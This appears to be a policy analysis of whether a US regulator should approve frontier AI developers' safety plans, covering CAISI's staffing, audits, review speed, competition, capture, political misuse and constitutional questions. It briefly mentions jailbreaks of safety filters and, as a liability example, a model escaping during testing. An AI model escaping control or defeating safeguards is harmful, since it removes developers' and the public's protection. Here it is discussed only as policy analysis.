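CAISI, the US center that evaluates advanced models, is not ready to judge developers' plans. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and its staff report to the White House. Its last director resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In June, a House panel approved a bill that would give the center a basis in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

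Britain has built up more expertise. The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models", and its staff studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the institute is a research body and depends largely on companies' cooperation. The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers, though many of its staff are lawyers and policy specialists rather than people who test models.

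| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | "Tiny" (ABC News) | Over 30 technical staff, probably an old figure | More than 125 in all (2025) | Several thousand |
| **Money** | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | About £66 million a year (2025) | About €46.5 million at its launch | $6.7 billion on research in half a year (2025) |
| **Pay** | Most federal salaries capped just below $200,000 | Technical jobs advertised at up to £145,000 (2025) | EU civil service scales | Often far above government pay |
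| **Model access** | Mostly voluntary | Mostly voluntary | Legal power to demand it | Complete |

In early 2025, OpenAI was reportedly spending more on research every three days than the British institute's entire annual budget. A regulator doesn't need to match that, because checking a safety argument costs much less than building a model. But it does need to hire some of the same people that developers hire, and Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States go to work for the government.

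Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI regulator could manage with far fewer, since the country has only about five to ten frontier developers. A staff of 300 experts would provide at least 30 for each developer. If each expert cost $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates for engineers in his proposed industry body, the total would be $300 million a year. That is three times the amount proposed for CAISI in the Great American AI Act draft, but only about 2 percent of what OpenAI alone was spending on research.

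Congress could make developers pay for the reviews of their plans. The FDA already charges drug companies this way, and AI Now cites an estimate that such fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. AI Now objects that the agency negotiates the fees with the industry and reports to companies on how it used them. A fixed levy that developers had no say in spending would avoid most of this problem.

### What could private auditors add?

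Independent verifiers could supply some of the missing staff, and can often pay more than a government can. Homewood and colleagues, in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), examine reviews in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people outside the company, but also see a risk of sensitive information leaking. A regulator could use these reviews to learn whether a company follows its plan, and spend its own experts' time on judging whether the plan is any good.

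Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose broader audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would get deep access to private information, verify the company's safety claims, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help a regulator decide how far to rely on a report. A report should carry less weight if the auditor spent two weeks reading documents the company chose than if the auditor could enter the building and question anyone.

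Guha and colleagues review research from several industries and conclude that audits are more accurate when the company does not choose or pay the auditor, cannot buy other services from it, and has no long relationship with it. They cite a randomized trial in India in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when the factories they inspected did not pay them. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and rechecked some of their readings, so pay was probably not the only cause.

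AI companies have already found ways to get flattering audits. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit. But it appears to have severely limited what the auditor examined, and it let people read the audit only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring tools, framed the questions for its own audit and then campaigned for New York City's law requiring audits.

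Developers that hire their own auditors this month, as six companies have promised the White House, will face the same temptation. A plan-approval law could remove much of it by having the regulator choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund. The regulator should also check the auditors' work. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Research suggests that its inspections improved audits, yet the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the more than 800 audits it reviewed for 2022. Frontier AI would involve perhaps ten major audits a year, so the regulator could recheck part of every one.

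### Does AI move too fast?

Guha and colleagues cite a median FDA review time of 10.1 months for standard drug applications in 2018. At that speed, a regulator that received Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its release date in February 2025 would have approved it in late December. By then, Anthropic had launched newer main models four times. Even a 90-day review would have been too slow, because every gap between those launches was shorter than 90 days.

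Developers change their plans less often than they release models. In 2025 Anthropic published two new versions of its framework, Google published two and OpenAI one. That year the three companies released 15 main models: six from OpenAI, six from Anthropic and three from Google. This count includes full-size general-purpose models and leaves out at least a dozen that were smaller, coding-only or openly downloadable.

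The number of decisions the regulator makes depends on what needs approval. In the last row of the table, the regulator approves each framework version, reviews each company once a year, and approves any main model that has reached a threshold for stronger safeguards, as in the Tarn example. Anthropic and OpenAI applied such safeguards against biological risk to seven of the 15 models.

| What the regulator does | Decisions in 2025 | Over two years at the same pace |
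|---|---|---|
| Approves each framework version | 5 | 10 |
| Approves each version and reviews each company yearly | 8 | 16 |
| Licenses each main model | 15 | 30 |
| Approves versions, reviews companies and approves models above a threshold | 15 | 30 to 38 |

The higher figure in the last row applies if every main model in the second year is above a threshold, which is likely because a company's new models usually keep the dangerous capabilities of its old ones. A regulator could then face more decisions than if it simply licensed models. Model releases do not seem to have slowed in 2026 either. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

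A regulator could make thirty to forty decisions in two years. The British institute studied about as many systems in the same length of time, although it did not have to defend its findings in court or inspect whole companies. The American chemical security programme, even with its backlog, got through that many plans in a month. Speed is the bigger problem, because a developer might have to wait for each decision while its next model was in training.

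The regulator could do fewer full reviews if it approved a safeguard for a range of models. Suppose outside testers had attacked Tarn's biology filters and the regulator had accepted the filters for any model up to a stated level of skill. Tarn could release a second model within that range after repeating a short set of tests, much as a medical device company can make changes that the FDA approved in advance. This would work only if the filters protected the new model as well as they protected the old one. The short tests would have to include fresh attacks, because jailbreaks that fail on one model may succeed on the next.

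## What would approval do to delay, competition and political power?

Even a regulator that judged every plan correctly would delay some useful models. It would also give officials power over a few companies whose products hundreds of millions of people use. Many opponents of approval worry about this at least as much as about the regulator's competence.

### How long would people wait?

American safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years (Castro 2026, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*), while AI developers often work in cycles of months. Some applicants never get an answer. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* describes a petition that General Motors filed in January 2018 for a self-driving car that didn't fit rules written for human drivers. The regulator took 15 months to ask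 for public comment, and General Motors withdrew the petition in 2020 without a decision.

The government's informal interventions in AI have been much shorter. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Even an 18-day restriction can be expensive, because Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) adds that Fable 5 came back with new guardrails that pass more requests to weaker models.

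The length of a delay depends partly on what the regulator demands. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed worried about one narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic stood to benefit from this argument, but given the British institute's test results, a regulator that refused approval over any jailbreak would probably refuse everyone.

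Waiting also affects defenders. If a hospital's security team waits three months for a model that can find flaws in its software, those flaws stay open that much longer. OpenAI's Greg Brockman calls the present a "defenders window", a limited time to repair systems before attackers get similar tools (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). However, a general release gives attackers the model on the same day.

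Anthropic dealt with this in the spring by giving Mythos to a small group of companies first so that they could strengthen their defenses. An approval law could allow the same during a review, which would remove much of the harm that delay does to defenders, but somebody would have to choose who gets early access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. That might work for twenty banks, but it would hardly work for thousands of hospitals.

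Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology writes on the website of Encode, an AI safety group, that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. She says barriers to release would lengthen the time when outsiders can't examine a model. This is a good argument against requiring approval only for releases, but a much weaker one against requiring approval of a plan that covers internal use, provided the regulator gives independent experts access to the model before release.

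### Would foreign developers gain?

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. Castro argues that approval would burden American companies while people who want to cause harm could download a foreign model.

Suppose an American developer has a six-month lead and waits 90 days for permission to release a model. The wait would halve its lead in the models customers can use. Its technical lead need not shrink, because its researchers can use the new model while they wait. That lead would shrink if the law also stopped large training runs, as Tarn's regulator did before its first decision.

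Congress could apply the law to every developer that sells in the United States, wherever it is based. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes banning unevaluated frontier systems from government computers. A foreign company that wanted federal customers would then have a reason to submit its models for evaluation. Neither measure would stop a criminal from downloading a model.

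American approval would therefore mostly give institutions time to prepare for dangerous abilities. If such an ability reaches free foreign models six months after it first appears in an American laboratory, banks and hospitals have at most six months. That time is useful, but less so as the gap narrows. The comparison also assumes that foreign governments do nothing, although China already tests chatbots before the public can use them.

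### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Preparing a plan and answering questions about it costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Lyons (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb such costs more easily than a startup can, so licensing could keep competitors out.

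Suppose approval costs each developer $20 million a year in staff, outside tests and paperwork. That would be about 0.15 percent of OpenAI's research spending at its 2025 rate, 1.4 percent of Tarn's, and 20 percent of the research spending of a startup that spends $100 million a year on it. A law that applied only above $1 billion in annual spending, the threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would exempt the startup.

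The threshold does less to reduce the cost of waiting. A newcomer that spends $1 billion a year would spend about $250 million during a 90-day review and might have nothing to sell, while an established rival could keep selling its previous model. The regulator could reduce this disadvantage by letting newcomers apply while their first large model is still in training. It could also publish approved plans for newcomers to build on. Some would copy them without thinking, as oil companies did when their spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico included walruses, which don't live there, but a reviewer can check for that.

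A threshold based on capability would cover dangerous models that cost little to build, but a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law applies. Small developers would need a cheap screening test, and the regulator would have to accept that it will sometimes miss a dangerous model.

Developers who publish their models' weights have more reason to worry. Their safety case for a dangerous model can't rely on safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards. Plan approval might amount to a ban on open release above a certain capability, even if the law didn't mention open models.

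Howard (2023) objects to licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that it would concentrate power and that society also needs the means to defend itself. Lehane says that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. If he is right, a high threshold would exempt most of them.

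A harder case is an American open model that is dangerous, but no more so than a Chinese model already available for download. Hadfield's proposed baseline compares a model only with tools that don't use AI, so the regulator would refuse the American model, even though this would protect almost nobody. The regulator might instead compare it with open models that people can already get, and allow it to be no more dangerous than those.

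### Could the industry capture its regulator?

A regulator of five to ten companies would get much of its knowledge from them. Some of its staff would have worked for these companies, and others might hope to work for them later. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doesn't think AI laboratories should write their own rules but accepts that regulators will need their technical input. Officials who rely on that input may come to treat whatever the largest developers do as good practice. A smaller developer with a different and perhaps safer method would then have to do more to justify it.

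Londoño expects regulatory capture in almost any system where an agency decides when a model is safe enough. Supporters of stronger rules also fear the companies' influence but draw the opposite conclusion. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards. They argued that experience has shown technology companies can't be trusted to write the rules for their own products.

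Developers already write their own frameworks, so a captured regulator might leave the rules largely unchanged. The public could still be worse off, because a weak plan would carry a government endorsement. Lyons warns that certification would give a "false sense of security", since even developers can't predict or eliminate all their models' failures.

Approval might also protect a company in court. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits over its safety. But a year later it let a patient sue a drug company over an inadequate warning even though the FDA had approved the label. An AI law should therefore specify whether approval blocks such lawsuits, or developers and victims will spend years litigating the question.

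OpenAI says that liability rules should not give companies "blanket safe harbors". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposal, calls this the hardest part to pin down because OpenAI states a principle without turning it into a workable standard. Ball's proposal, which would protect developers from lawsuits if they voluntarily obtain certification, does set limits. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a developer could still be sued if its model escaped during testing or did harm while the developer itself was using it.

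The simplest rule would be that approval is no defense. Developers would then gain less from approval, but they would still have a reason to fix dangers the regulator missed. Even so, a jury might give a company credit for having an approved plan.

### Could a government use approval as a weapon?

The Trump administration has already punished an AI developer for political reasons, according to a federal judge. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred contractors from using its products on government projects. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

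Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation that month and ruled on August 27 that it was illegal. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that officials acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She also wrote that they had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

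Despite the court ruling, a Pentagon official said in September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the department, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The department had also restricted Anthropic under a different rule, and a court in Washington declined to suspend those restrictions while that case continued, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. By June the Pentagon had already replaced about two-thirds of the systems it had built on Anthropic's models.

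Castro argues that this dispute would have gone very differently if the government could easily have delayed all of Anthropic's commercial releases. He is probably right. The Pentagon could take away government business, but a regulator that had to approve Anthropic's plan could have threatened nearly all of its income. Retaliation by a regulator would also be harder to prove. Judge Lin could rely on officials' public attacks on the company, but a hostile regulator could say it had more questions about a biology filter.

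Castro's argument is weaker where it assumes that a government without approval power can't hold up releases. Two months after he wrote, Londoño called the administration's approach to Fable and GPT-5.6 a "licensing system in disguise". He opposes FDA-style approval but thinks the informal version is in some ways worse, because a regulator with a statute would have to give reasons and allow an appeal. Dean Ball also complains, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that even the administration doesn't seem to know what a company must do to satisfy it. By August, the White House reportedly did not intend to publish its testing framework, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026).

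A government could also use approval to influence models' output. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, first on safety and eventually on speech. Something similar happened in broadcasting in July 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS News. Officials have also put pressure on AI companies over their models' output, even without the power to stop a chatbot's release. In the same month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's idea of neutrality, and Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from AI companies whose chatbots had ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism.

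Plan approval gives officials somewhat less room for this than model licensing, because a plan mostly covers tests, security and responsibilities. But an official could still insist that a plan's list of risks include "misinformation" and then argue about what that means. The Cato Institute suggests, in comments on a different bill, that safety duties should be neutral about content and require its suppression only to prevent a short list of catastrophic harms. The drawback of such a list is that the regulator would have to ask Congress for more power when a new kind of danger appeared.

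### Is approval constitutional?

The First Amendment generally forbids prior restraint, which means requiring people to get the government's permission before they publish. Castro thinks AI models resemble publications more than drugs. If courts agreed with him completely, a licensing requirement for AI models would be very hard to defend. The Supreme Court has occasionally allowed advance review, as in a 1965 case about film censorship, but said the censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Approval laws usually put that burden on the applicant.

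Courts have not settled how far models count as speech. In 1999 an appeals panel held that the government couldn't require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption software, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a final decision. The ruling for Anthropic protected the company's criticism of the government, but EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that the judge left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech.

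A model can also take actions, such as breaking into a computer, and the government may regulate break-ins without regulating opinions. On that view, a plan that requires an isolated test network raises little First Amendment difficulty, unlike one that controls what a chatbot may say about elections. Even lighter duties, such as reporting, can raise First Amendment problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the law probably compelled speech.

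Congress can delegate the details of approval to an agency if the law sets an intelligible principle to guide the agency's decisions. The Supreme Court applied this fairly lenient test again in 2025, when it upheld a system of telecommunications fees that a private company helps to administer under government supervision. A law that required a regulator to approve "good" plans would invite a legal challenge, so it would be safer for the law to name the risks and the evidence required.

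A developer could challenge a refusal in court as arbitrary. Judges tend to defer to agencies on technical predictions, and when they find a mistake they usually send the decision back to the agency instead of granting approval themselves. The developer would still have more protection than Anthropic had in June, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review.

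### Who wants what?

The coalition that wrote to the Senate asked for government standards and audits, more examination of models before companies use them even internally, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. It did not ask for approval of developers' plans. ARI has set out a more detailed position elsewhere. It wants the government to provide independent checks until a private market for them develops, and to keep the authority to step in afterwards.

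OpenAI's position has changed several times. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. The idea had wider support in the field then, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested licensing the release and potentially the development of frontier models, while warning against overregulation. According to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026), Altman urged Congress in June 2026 to reject approval before release and pay for more government testing instead. Under OpenAI's proposal that month, the tests would eventually become compulsory, but CAISI could only recommend changes.

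By September OpenAI wanted more regulation and endorsed a federal plan for compulsory outside reviews, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. Altman welcomed "consistent safety requirements" from Congress but said OpenAI wouldn't wait for them. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now writes safety cases before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. Altman did not ask again in these statements for a regulator whose consent OpenAI would need.

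Lyons suggests that economists weren't surprised by Altman's request in 2023, since established companies often welcome regulation that keeps rivals out. That theory doesn't easily explain OpenAI's position in 2026, when the company was much larger and should have wanted a licence even more. OpenAI may have found a licence less attractive once it could delay GPT-5.6. Self-interest can explain either position, so it is a poor guide to whether the policy is good.

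In June, Anthropic's chief executive called for the government to have legal power to block dangerous models. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted that the proposal would bring accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance. Two days after the proposal, the government cut off Anthropic's models. Anthropic repeated that it supported a blocking power, as long as the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But the bill it circulated in the fall would have made that power very hard to use. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes Anthropic, which had a reputation for safety, as suddenly on the defensive.

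| | What they want | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Americans for Responsible Innovation and allies** | Binding government standards and compulsory audits | Companies can't be trusted to set their own rules |
| **Cato (Londoño)** | A statute with clear limits, for significant risks only | Informal control gives the president too much power |
| **AEI (Lyons)** | Testing by companies, backed by lawsuits | Approval favors large companies and can't guarantee safety |
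| **International Center for Law & Economics** | Existing laws first, new rules after more evidence | Early rules may be wrong and hard to undo |
| **OpenAI** | Compulsory tests and audits, with no veto | Developers should remain responsible for releases |
| **Anthropic** | A power to block models through a fair legal process | Some releases may be too dangerous |

The International Center for Law & Economics cites private spaceflight to support its case for waiting. In 2004 Congress barred most federal passenger safety rules for years so that companies could experiment and regulators could learn. Passengers had to give informed consent, but companies still needed a licence for each launch to protect people on the ground. The potential victims of an AI-assisted attack are more like the people on the ground than the passengers, so the example supports some form of advance permission for frontier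 AI.

The center also comes close to endorsing plan approval for medical devices. It suggests that the FDA could approve a manufacturer's system for testing and monitoring its software, then let the software improve within set limits. For device makers, this would replace a stricter form of approval, whereas frontier developers would face a new burden. Still, the center's position shows that someone can dislike product-by-product approval and see some use in approving a company's methods.

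### What would the safeguards cost?

**Decision deadlines** stop officials from blocking a developer by doing nothing. OpenAI would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline for lack of staff or equipment. An administration that disliked the tests could then make them meaningless by underfunding CAISI. Deadlines can also rush decisions. In 2008 Carpenter and two other researchers reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later leave the market for safety reasons, though the agency disputed their data.

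If the regulator has to **publish its reasons**, developers can see what it expects, and outsiders can notice when it treats two companies differently. Anthropic's directive in June gave no specific details of the security concern. But a full explanation of why a safeguard failed could help people defeat it. The regulator could give the complete reasons to the developer and an appeal body and publish a shorter version, but the public would have to trust it about the reasons it left out.

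**Independent appeal** matters most when the regulator has a political motive. It would have to be fast, because a model can be out of date within five months, and Anthropic waited longer than that for its ruling against the Pentagon. A panel of technical experts could decide within weeks, but most people who know enough to sit on it will have worked for a developer or the government. A panel that can overrule the regulator can also approve a dangerous model.

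The effect of an **expiry date** depends on whether it applies to the approval or to the law. If an approval expires, the developer has to keep its plan current, but each renewal gives officials another chance to demand favors. One remedy is to let the old approval continue until the regulator decides, at the risk of leaving a weak plan in force. If the law itself expires, as the International Center for Law & Economics recommends for AI rules, Congress has to reconsider whether approval is working, but it may fail to act. Congress let the American programme that approved chemical plants' security plans lapse in July 2023, some years after the programme's staff had cleared their backlog.
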